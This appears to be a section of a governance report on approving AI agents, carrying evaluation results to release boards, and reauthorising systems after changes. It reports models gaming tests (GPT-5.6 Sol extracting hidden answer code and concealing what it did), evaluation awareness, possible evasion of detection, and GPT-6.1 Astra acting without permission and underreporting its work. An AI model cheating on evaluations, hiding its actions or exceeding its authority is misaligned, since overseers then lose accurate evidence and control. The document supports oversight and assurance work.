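Participants could set each standing rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Only 15 excessive actions ran automatically. The weak result therefore mostly reflects what people approved when asked, and does not show that firm limits fail.

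The comparison has other weaknesses. Yan recruited extra participants only for the standing-rules group, so assignment was not fully random. Some actions beyond the task, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, could also be welcome. A private user can approve extra help from an assistant, but a bank clerk has no right to extend the authority the bank gave an agent. Participants in all three groups reported high control, so an assessor who only interviewed them would have missed the differences.

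### Approving actions, plans or exceptions

A firm can also change what it asks people to approve. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where it fits best | Main weakness | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A few serious actions | Approval fatigue | Seed errors late in a busy shift |
| Approve a plan | Long tasks with many small steps | The agent may depart from the plan | Change an action after approval, and check that the software asks again |
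| Review exceptions | Many routine actions with clear limits | Nobody sees errors that fall within the limits | Sample the actions that no one reviewed |

NIST compares excessive approval requests to an attack in which criminals keep sending login requests until the victim accepts one. It mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as one way to reduce the number of requests. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar Plan Mode, where the user can edit and approve the whole plan before the agent starts, and can still interrupt later. But a sensible plan to "send the auditor a report" would not stop the agent from putting raw invoice rows in the file. The approval should therefore set limits on the data, the recipient and the result.

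Many experienced users already supervise AI agents without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. That may be right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the figures don't show how often they stopped something harmful.

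A person who is referred only the exceptions may still decide badly. In Yan's study, the AI model referred all seven excessive actions to users and cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, but users still approved 46% of the excessive actions. The exception screen therefore needs its own seeded-error test.

The bank can use different approval arrangements for different actions. Software could freeze suspicious accounts within set limits, because a clerk can quickly lift a freeze. A team leader would still approve each permanent closure. If only 20 of the 300 daily requests then need individual approval, careful review takes one hour a day instead of 15. The bank can use some of the saved time to check a random sample of the other 280.

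## How evaluation results reach the people who decide

A team leader at a bank who approves account closures relies on someone's earlier decision to release the fraud model. The people who make release decisions rarely run the tests themselves. They see results that others have analysed and summarised, and anyone who handles a result can leave out something that would have changed the decision.

### From test to decision

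Suppose the imaginary bank wants to replace version 4 of its fraud model with version 5, and its rules require at least 95% accuracy. The evaluation team runs version 5 on 1,000 past cases in which investigators have established whether there was fraud. The software crashes on 40 of them. The model gets 931 of the other 960 right.

Leaving out the crashes: 931 / 960 ≈ 97.0%

Counting the crashes as errors: 931 / 1,000 = 93.1%

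The model passes only if the analyst leaves out the crashes. That is reasonable if a faulty test computer caused them. But if the model crashed because it can't handle customers with long transaction histories, it will crash in live use too. The release board can't consider this if it sees only "97% accurate" in its papers.

The board could lose other information on the way:

| Step | What happens at the bank | What the board no longer knows |
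|---|---|---|
| Raw test | The team tests version 5.0, then engineers change it and prepare version 5.1 for release | Which version the results describe |
| Raw test | All 1,000 cases come from personal accounts, but the bank will also use the model on business accounts | The test conditions |
| Analysis | The analyst leaves out the crashes | The failed runs |
| Summary | A slide gives "97%" without the 95% interval of about 96% to 98% | The uncertainty |
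| Recommendation | The head of evaluation recommends approval and omits a colleague's objection | The dissent |
| Decision | The slides arrive an hour before the vote | Whether there was time to investigate |

A weak test for dangerous abilities can make a model look safer than it is, so the conditions of these tests need particular care. Testers call the work of getting a model's best performance "elicitation". In an October 2024 self-review, which is kept on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and its internal capability report disclosed the gap so that readers could judge for themselves.

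### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published three very different results for the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person would need, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explained.

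METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR's method fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task of length *t* is:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* = *h*, that chance is 1/2.

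The calculation depends on what counts as a success, and GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

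The scoring rule can change the estimated time horizon. In a hypothetical set of ten attempts at tasks that take a person 24 hours, a model completes three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. If METR counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 3 in 10, or 30%. If it discards the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 3 in 7, or 43%. If it counts cheating as success, the rate is 6 in 10, or 60%. The first two rates point to a time horizon shorter than 24 hours, and the third points to a longer one.

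METR's actual results differed far more:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A decision-maker who received only the 11.3-hour figure would see a model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, by Transformer's comparison, and would learn nothing about the cheating. The 270-hour figure, almost seven working weeks, counts dishonestly completed tasks as successes. The 71-hour figure discards the cheating, which left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The top of its interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

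METR's estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was less uncertain. It was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top is 8 times the bottom under the standard method and almost 900 times with the cheating discarded.

METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

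A short summary could keep the important details: "METR's standard method gives an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding runs with cheating raises the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raises it above 270. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested this way."

### When a model recognises a test

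A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. A test for misbehaviour may then not show the release board how the model will act in use.

Let *q* be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and let *a* be the share of tests it recognises. Suppose that it never misbehaves in those. The rate that testers observe, *o*, is:

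*o* = (1 − *a*)*q*, so *q* = *o* / (1 − *a*)

If the model recognises 80% of the tests and testers see misbehaviour in 1% of all runs, the rate in ordinary use could be 5%. Recognition also weakens clean results. Normally, 299 clean runs would rule out a 1% failure rate, but if the model recognised 80% of them, only about 60 are informative, and they can rule out only a rate of about 5%.

Testers can't apply this correction directly because they don't know *a*. They can count the runs in which a model's written reasoning mentions a test, but the model may recognise other tests without mentioning them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and adds that the older model already recognised tests without saying so.

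Models don't always behave better in tests, though. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on OpenAI's research, describes models that reasoned more about how they were being evaluated. These models followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. OpenAI recommends combining fixed tests with observation of real use and with audits in which AI agents search for bad behaviour. Each method has a weakness. Fixed tests, for example, cover only known risks, and the audits don't show how often a problem occurs in practice.

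OpenAI detected and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, including by concealing what it had done. METR found this reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would probably detect worse tendencies too. If a future model showed far fewer problems, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to evade detection. A release board can therefore ask whether a dangerous model would have produced equally good results in the same test. If so, a pass is weak evidence of safety. METR thinks outsiders can't rule out evasion through ordinary pre-release testing, because ruling it out would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

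### Tracing a decision backward

To check whether evaluation results reached decision-makers intact, an assessor can start with a signed release decision and work backward. She lists every factual claim in it, finds the raw results behind each one, and repeats the calculation. She also compares the version, test conditions and dates in the decision with those in the results. The dates matter because evidence produced after the signature can't have informed the decision.

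For the bank's release of version 5, the assessor might find this:

| Claim in the signed decision | What the assessor recovers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The model is 97% accurate | The raw results give 97.0% only without the 40 crashes | Partly supported |
| The bank tested the version it is releasing | The test log names version 5.0, and the release system names 5.1 | Contradicted |
| The model is no less accurate for older customers | A chart on a slide, with no data behind it | Unsupported |
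| Clerks can reject its recommendations | A test in which rejected closures did not go ahead | Supported |

Only one of the four claims is fully supported, but the assessor should also ask which claims the decision depended on. The board might have approved the model without the chart, but it probably would not have approved an untested version. The results for version 5.0 may still apply to version 5.1, depending on what the engineers changed.

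Backward tracing also shows where evidence came from. Suppose a company's release papers claimed that independent testing had found GPT-5.6 Sol to be below the Critical threshold. A reviewer would trace the claim to METR's post, and from there to METR's judgement of the long-term trend and to scores that OpenAI supplied. METR reached its own conclusion, but some of its evidence came from the company whose model it was assessing.

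A bank may make only a dozen release decisions a year, few enough for the assessor to trace them all. If there are too many to trace, she should choose those with the most serious consequences, plus a few at random.

### Tracing a finding forward

Backward tracing can miss a bad result that never reached the board's decision papers. To find one, the assessor starts with a bad result in the raw test logs, the analysts' notes or the list of reported faults, and traces it forward towards the board. She should not choose results from the decision papers, because those have already reached the board.

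The finding must reach someone who can delay or refuse the release, and early enough for that person to act. If it arrives at time *t*₁, the response takes *r*, and the release is at *t*₂, then the condition is:

*t*₁ + *r* ≤ *t*₂

Suppose an analyst discovers on a Monday that version 5 often flags customers who have just sold a house. The finding reaches the release board on Thursday of the following week, the day before the release. Investigating it properly would take five working days. Although the board had the finding before the release, this case still fails the test unless the board postponed the release.

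The bank can approve the release and still pass the test. The board can read the finding, decide that clerks will catch the mistakes, and accept the remaining risk with its reasons on record. The control fails if the analyst's manager leaves the finding out, because the manager has then made that choice for the board.

If the logs contain few adverse findings, the assessor can arrange for an analyst to report a fictitious fault through the normal channel, then track who receives it and when. The board's chair must agree to the exercise beforehand and tell the board about it before the board votes.

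OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is a public example of an evaluation finding that led to action. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), preliminary evaluations in August suggested that the company could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for a final determination. After further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold.

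Someone with the power to stop work evidently received the August finding while it was still uncertain. But the example comes from OpenAI's own announcements, which are a poor sample for a forward trace because they would not include a finding that led to no action.

### What a decision record contains

A decision record should let someone who was absent work out what the decision-makers knew and why they decided as they did. For a release, it needs:

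- the system and version, the purpose, and the limits and end date of the authorisation
- the papers that the decision-makers received, unaltered, with the time they arrived
- a link from each important claim to the test results and conditions behind it
- the number of failed, excluded and repeated runs, and how the analyst counted them
- the uncertainty in the results, including signs that the model recognised the tests
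- the recommendation and who made it, with any objections in the objectors' own words
- the decision, the date, the name of each person who made it and their right to do so
- the reasons, including why the decision-makers accepted a known problem or overruled an objection
- any conditions on the release, and who must check them

Minutes that read "the board noted the evaluation results and approved version 5" contain almost none of this. The full record may fit on two pages if it links to the test results instead of copying them. The bank should also save the linked files in a form that nobody can change; otherwise an analyst might later correct a spreadsheet and unintentionally erase what the board saw.

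Summaries written to show consensus can easily omit objections. The person writing the record could ask each objector to confirm the wording before the vote. If no one objected, the record should name the people who had the chance to, since an analyst's silence is little evidence of agreement if they never saw the recommendation.

### Short summaries and full reports

A full report gives more evidence than a summary, but only to people who read it. At two minutes a page, a board member needs almost seven hours to read a 200-page report. Someone with a day's notice and three other decisions to make will probably just read the introduction and look at the charts, which gives them a worse summary than a careful analyst would write.

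A short summary gives its author a lot of power over the decision, even when the author is honest. The head of evaluation may leave out crashes because she believes they don't matter, and a board that sees only her slide can't question that judgement. She may also have spent months on the model and want to see it released.

Summaries of evaluation results are especially likely to leave out uncertainty. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it also disclosed that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. "Threshold not crossed" would be an accurate summary, but it would give a decision-maker no reason to ask for more evidence.

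A good compromise is to give decision-makers a one- or two-page summary that links each claim to the full report, and to have someone outside the evaluation team study the whole report, with the option of adding objections to the summary. That reader needs enough time and some technical knowledge. The decision-makers can then concentrate on the disputed points.

Safety cases take this idea further. They are structured arguments that connect claims about risk to evidence, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability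 can bring behaviour that is hard to predict.

The bank can test its summaries with little effort. It gives the summary of a past release to one experienced manager and the full report to another, and asks each whether to approve the release and on what conditions. The two managers could disagree because of their personal preferences, so the bank should repeat the exercise with several pairs. If the readers of the full reports keep asking for conditions that the others don't, the summaries are leaving out something important.

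### Who decides at three AI laboratories

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a framework for handling severe risks from its models, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, gives the most detail about who sees the evidence. The table compares it with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025).

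| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Internal experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues criticise it | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards | Staff evaluate the model and prepare a response if it nears a dangerous capability |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Company governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council |
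| Who can object or intervene | Staff can report breaches anonymously, and an independent trust can require an outside review | Staff can report breaches, and the board can reverse a decision | The AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how the company applies the framework |

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns may no longer be accurate. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. Google DeepMind revised its own in September 2025. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework lists three councils that might approve a response, but doesn't specify which one makes the final decision.

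Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer receive a Risk Report along with the internal feedback, which gives objections a formal route to the people who decide. But the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent trust in the table, normally receive the report only after the two executives have approved it. The board and the trust must approve it themselves if Anthropic's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

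Outside reviewers' comments may also come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It wants these reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, but does not yet require this. A full outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information.

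Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model, so an assessor tracing a particular release will need other documents too. For a release between reports, she would look for the model's system card, a report that developers publish with a new model, or the separate risk analysis that the policy requires when a model is significantly more capable.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, so there is also more than one decision to trace at OpenAI. Evidence that justifies giving a model to employees may not justify giving it to the public.

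### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

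Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reported that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used external tools even when this could be unsafe. The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it work through obstacles, so the decision-makers probably had evidence on both. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

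The finding passed the most important part of a forward trace because it reached people who could stop the release, and they did. But very little of the decision record is public. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations but did not name them. The press accounts also gave no scores or pass mark, and did not report who made the recommendation, who made the final decision or whether anyone disagreed.

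The missing scores became more important when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi's quotations from its system card, this model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds similar to one of the reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Without comparable results for all three models, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 was much better than GPT-6.1 or OpenAI accepted a weakness it had previously rejected.

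Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be responsible for making it. But a public body would need the same evidence and would face the same problem if it received only a summary.

### What outsiders cannot verify

A published framework describes how a company intends to make decisions, but outsiders usually can't see whether the company follows it. They may not even be able to establish who assesses the risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI maintained that the team still existed.

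Outside testers see more, but they work under conditions that can limit what they publish. METR's agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

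In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deeper access to its models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the organisations may see unreleased versions, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers involved, depending on what each assessment needs.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers of Apollo's reports will therefore be able to see some of the places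 where evidence is missing, but not what that evidence would have shown.

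## When a change requires a new authorisation

Test results describe a system as it was when tested. An organisation may later replace the model or use the system for something else, so an assessor has to establish what the organisation authorised and which changes would end that authorisation.

An authorisation covers a particular system, used for a particular purpose under particular conditions. If the imaginary bank lets fraud team leaders close personal accounts on recommendations from version 4 of its fraud model, the authorisation doesn't cover version 5, business accounts or closures by a clerk. It also depends on reviewers having time to read the recommendations properly, although nobody wrote this down. They had enough time when the bank approved the arrangement, because the model made 300 recommendations a day. If that number triples, the same reviewers can only skim. The bank should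 write the expected volume into the authorisation, along with anything else the decision-makers took for granted.

### Dates, events and monitoring

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018) gives US federal agencies a procedure for authorising computer systems. A senior official first accepts the risk of running the system. The official may later reauthorise it, which is a new decision made at a single point in time. Under the alternative, ongoing authorisation, the official receives up-to-date information about the system and decides, at agreed intervals or after certain events, whether the risk is still acceptable.

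The three usual ways to limit an authorisation have different weaknesses:

| Limit | If nobody acts | Main weakness | Test in a copy of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed end date | The authorisation lapses | A change made the day after approval may go unreviewed until the end date | Set the clock to the day after the end date and try to close an account |
| A list of events | The authorisation continues | Someone has to notice the event | Make a listed change and check that closures stop |
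| Continuous monitoring | The authorisation usually continues | The monitoring may not measure what changed | Feed in bad results and see who receives them and what they decide |

If changes are equally likely at any time, an authorisation that lasts a year leaves each change unreviewed for six months on average. Monitoring and reviews triggered by events can shorten this delay. NIST (2021) explained in an FAQ that the current edition of SP 800-37 relies more on continuous monitoring than the previous one and adds a task for ongoing authorisation. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a reference page on the authorisation control in SP 800-53, states that robust monitoring reduces the need for separate reauthorisations. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, a guide from a company that builds software for the US government, advises officials to sign a memorandum that sets a review frequency instead of an end date.

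A bank should be more cautious about removing end dates from its authorisations. An ongoing authorisation may continue even if the monitoring report stops arriving or the official who reads it leaves. The bank could use a list of events that trigger a new authorisation to catch the changes it expects, monitoring to catch some of the others, and an end date in case both fail.

### Which changes the existing processes notice

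The table shows how nine kinds of change apply to the bank. The entries are typical, and an assessor should check each one against the bank's own processes.

| What changes | Example | Likely to notice | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 5 replaces version 4 | Release, if the bank installs the model itself | Access management, because the logins stay the same |
| Instructions | An engineer tells an agent to clear its queue faster | Release, if it treats instructions as software | Access management |
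| Tools | The agent gains a tool for making payments | Access management, because the tool needs a permission | Evaluation, unless someone requests a new test |
| Users | Call-centre staff start using the closure screen | Access management | Evaluation, because the model is the same |
| Data | The model starts receiving transactions from a bank that the firm has bought | Evaluation, if it checks live results | Release, because nobody installed anything |
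| Volume | Recommendations rise from 300 a day to 900 | Incident response, if a backlog sets off an alarm | Release and access management |
| Purpose | Loan officers start using the fraud score to refuse loans | Standards, if they list the permitted uses | Access management, because the officers could already see the score |
| Supplier | Another company buys the supplier and moves its staff | Standards, if they require suppliers to give notice | Evaluation |
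| Surroundings | Criminals change their methods | Incident response, after losses rise | Release |

The last five can happen without anyone at the bank installing software or granting a permission, so they may never generate a change request. The same is true of a new model version if the supplier runs the model on its own computers. To detect such an update, the bank can send the model the same 200 past cases every week and compare the answers. If the answers normally vary a little, the bank should look for differences larger than usual.

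Gradual changes are easy to miss. Suppose the bank reviews the authorisation if volume rises by more than 10% in a month, and volume grows by 5% a month for a year:

300 × 1.05¹² ≈ 539 recommendations a day

Volume has risen by 80%, but no single month's increase triggered a review. The bank should compare today's volume with the volume at the time of the authorisation rather than with last month's. It should compare the instructions with those in place at the authorisation too, since twenty harmless edits can add up to a different task.

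For each of the nine kinds of change, the assessor can find the most recent example and ask who noticed it, when, and whether that person told anyone entitled to renew the authorisation. An access administrator who approves a payment tool has noticed the change, but the control still fails if the risk committee never hears about it.

### How four sets of rules separate changes

Most organisations could not give every change a full review, so they need a rule for deciding which changes can go ahead without one. They can borrow from published rules for cloud computing, medical devices and AI.

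The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for US government agencies. It uses the definition of a significant change from SP 800-37, which FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* quotes as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), launched in June, tells providers to sort these changes by asking a series of questions. A change to the service's certification class requires a new assessment. Otherwise, the provider chooses among three types:

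- **Routine recurring** changes, such as regular software fixes, require no notice.
- **Adaptive** changes require notice within 10 business days after the provider finishes. One example is adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal customers' data to new services.
- **Transformative** changes require notice at least 30 business days before the provider starts, and again at least 10 business days before. The provider must also report within 5 business days of finishing the change and of verifying it. One example is a new AI feature that trains on federal customers' data.

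Each notice must explain the provider's choice of type, include an impact analysis and name the person who approved the change. The provider must also record how it sorted its changes, and FedRAMP can ask to see those records. In an emergency, the provider may act first and supply the notices afterwards. Existing providers have until 2027 to adopt the rules. A preview edition from FedRAMP links the sorting step to CM-4, the SP 800-53 control for analysing the impact of changes, so a firm that already uses CM-4 can add these questions to that analysis.

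FedRAMP's change categories suit cloud security better than decisions about customers. An edit to an agent's instructions could look like a regular software improvement, which requires no notice, yet change which accounts the agent closes. A replacement fraud model might count as an adaptive change, and notice ten days after the switch would come too late for customers who had already lost their accounts.

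The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device seek permission for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the August 2025 edition of the FDA's guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

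The bank could write a similar plan for its fraud model. The plan might let engineers retrain the model every quarter on new transactions from personal accounts, provided the retrained model gets at least 95% of 1,000 past cases right and wrongly flags no more older customers than before. It would not let them change the score threshold or add business accounts. An assessor could check each retraining against the plan. But the bank has to know in advance what it wants to change and how to test it, so a plan like this does little to deal with a new kind of fraud.

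The EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to an AI system after its release that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider set out in the initial assessment don't count as substantial. Once the high-risk duties apply, a change of purpose could also affect firms that only use AI. If the bank used its fraud model, which is not on the high-risk list, to judge whether customers were creditworthy, the system could become high-risk and the bank could take on the provider's duties.

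The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models, who give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. Developers must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined this explanation. These grounds can include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, or a discovery that casts doubt on the original tests. If developers change the model deliberately, they must finish the update before releasing the change. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

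| Rules | What can go ahead | What needs more |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Most changes, with notice before or after the larger ones | A change of certification class needs a new assessment |
| FDA | Changes inside an authorised plan | Changes outside the plan may need a new submission |
| EU AI Act | Planned changes, and changes that affect neither compliance nor purpose | A substantial modification to a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment |
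| EU Code of Practice | Changes that leave the case for acceptable risk intact | Anything that materially undermines the case needs an updated report |

The Code deals most directly with changes outside the system, because a developer may have to update its report even if the model has not changed. But the report goes to the AI Office, so a bank that uses the model may never see it. The bank's contract with the supplier should therefore require notice of important changes.

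All four also rely on the company to judge its own changes, at least at first. A provider that wants to avoid a six-week wait has a reason to call a change adaptive, so an assessor at the bank should independently reclassify a sample of the changes that staff labelled minor.

### When evidence stops supporting authority

A firm can also choose its triggers by asking what would make each piece of evidence behind the authorisation stop applying. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) formalises this idea in a model where an agent's authority depends on the evidence that currently supports it.

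The model separates valid evidence from applicable evidence. For example, the bank has authentic, recent results from testing its dormant-account agent on personal accounts last month. If it then gives the agent business accounts, those results are still valid, but they don't apply to the new work.

Let *E*ₜ be all the evidence at time *t*, and let *X*ₜ be the state of the system and its surroundings. The evidence that counts is:

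*E*ₜ\* = {*e* ∈ *E*ₜ : Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)}

This evidence supports a set of claims, *C*ₜ, such as "the agent can recognise a dormant account". A policy, *P*, then determines how much authority the claims justify:

*A*ₜ = *F*(*A*ₘₐₓ, *X*ₜ, *E*ₜ\*, *C*ₜ, *P*), where *A*ₜ ≤ *A*ₘₐₓ

*A*ₘₐₓ is the most authority the organisation has agreed to give the agent, and "≤" means no more permissive in any respect. When the bank adds business accounts, the claim about recognising dormant accounts is no longer supported for those accounts. The policy might then require human approval for business accounts and let the agent continue with personal ones.

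Shajari tested the model with a simulated trading agent that could place live orders of up to $10,000, within an overall ceiling of $30,000. When the market entered conditions that the tests had not covered, the software cut the agent's limit to $1,000 and allowed it only to propose orders, not place them, even though the agent itself had not changed. The software restored the agent's authority when the market returned to normal.

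With the same evidence, a more tolerant policy let the agent keep trading live with a $5,000 limit. Someone still has to decide how much risk to accept when evidence lapses, because the model cannot determine this. In another test, changing the colours of a dashboard correctly had no effect on the agent's authority.

Authority can also shrink between approval and action. Shajari's model numbers each version of an agent's authority and attaches the current number to every approved action. He gives this illustration:

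1. The system approves an order under version 41 and puts it in a queue.
2. New evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42.
3. The program that submits orders finds that the order carries the number 41, and rejects it.
4. If the policy allows another attempt, the order goes through the whole approval process again under version 42.

Nobody edited the policy in this example, so a system that looked only for new rules or permissions would have submitted the order.

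The bank has the same problem, because staff approve closures during the day and a program carries them out at night. If the risk committee withdraws the fraud model's authorisation at 6pm, the program could still carry out every closure that staff approved that afternoon. To check whether it would, the assessor can approve a dummy closure in a test copy of the system, withdraw the authorisation, and run the night program.

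The evidence for the model is thin. The queue is only an illustration. In the actual test, an action approved under version 1 went straight to a checkpoint after the software had moved to version 2, and the checkpoint rejected it before it reached the simulated broker. Shajari worked alone, wrote both the software and the tests, and has patents pending on related ideas. The tests also supplied the software with each change and relied on a list of which evidence depended on what, so they don't show whether the method would detect an unexpected change in a real bank.

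The version check also can't recall an order that an outside broker has already accepted, or catch a change made between the check and the broker's acceptance. A single version number covers all of an agent's authority, so if the trading limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000, the checkpoint rejects a waiting $500 order even though the new limit allows it.

### When the evidence fails but the system stays the same

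In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks for testing AI models. It estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The models with published scores had not changed, but their scores had become weaker evidence.

Suppose the bank lets a coding agent make small changes to its software without review, partly because the agent solved 60% of the 731 tasks, or 439. About 219 tasks are broken, which leaves 512 sound ones. If the broken tasks rejected every answer, all 439 successes came from sound tasks:

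439 / 512 ≈ 86%

If they accepted every answer, only 220 successes came from sound tasks:

(439 − 219) / 512 ≈ 43%

The true figure probably lies well within these extremes, but a bank that required at least 55% can no longer tell from the overall score whether the agent qualifies. It could rerun the test on valid tasks or rely on tests of its own software.

The bank's release and access controls would not detect a problem like this, because nothing happened inside the bank. The bank needs a list of the evidence that supports each authorisation, and someone has to watch for news about the outside tests on that list. An assessor can test this by picking one benchmark and asking the bank to name every authorisation that relies on it. If the bank takes three weeks to answer, it will be slow to respond when the benchmark fails.

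### Replaying past changes

To find out whether its triggers are any good, the bank can run past changes through them. The replay test has four steps:

1. Collect every change from the past year that could have affected the system.
2. Ask two experienced people to label each change as material or trivial, without looking at the triggers. A change is material if someone should have reconsidered the authorisation before the bank kept relying on it.
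3. Ask another person to apply the written triggers to each change, without seeing the labels.
4. Count the material changes that the triggers missed and the trivial ones they caught.

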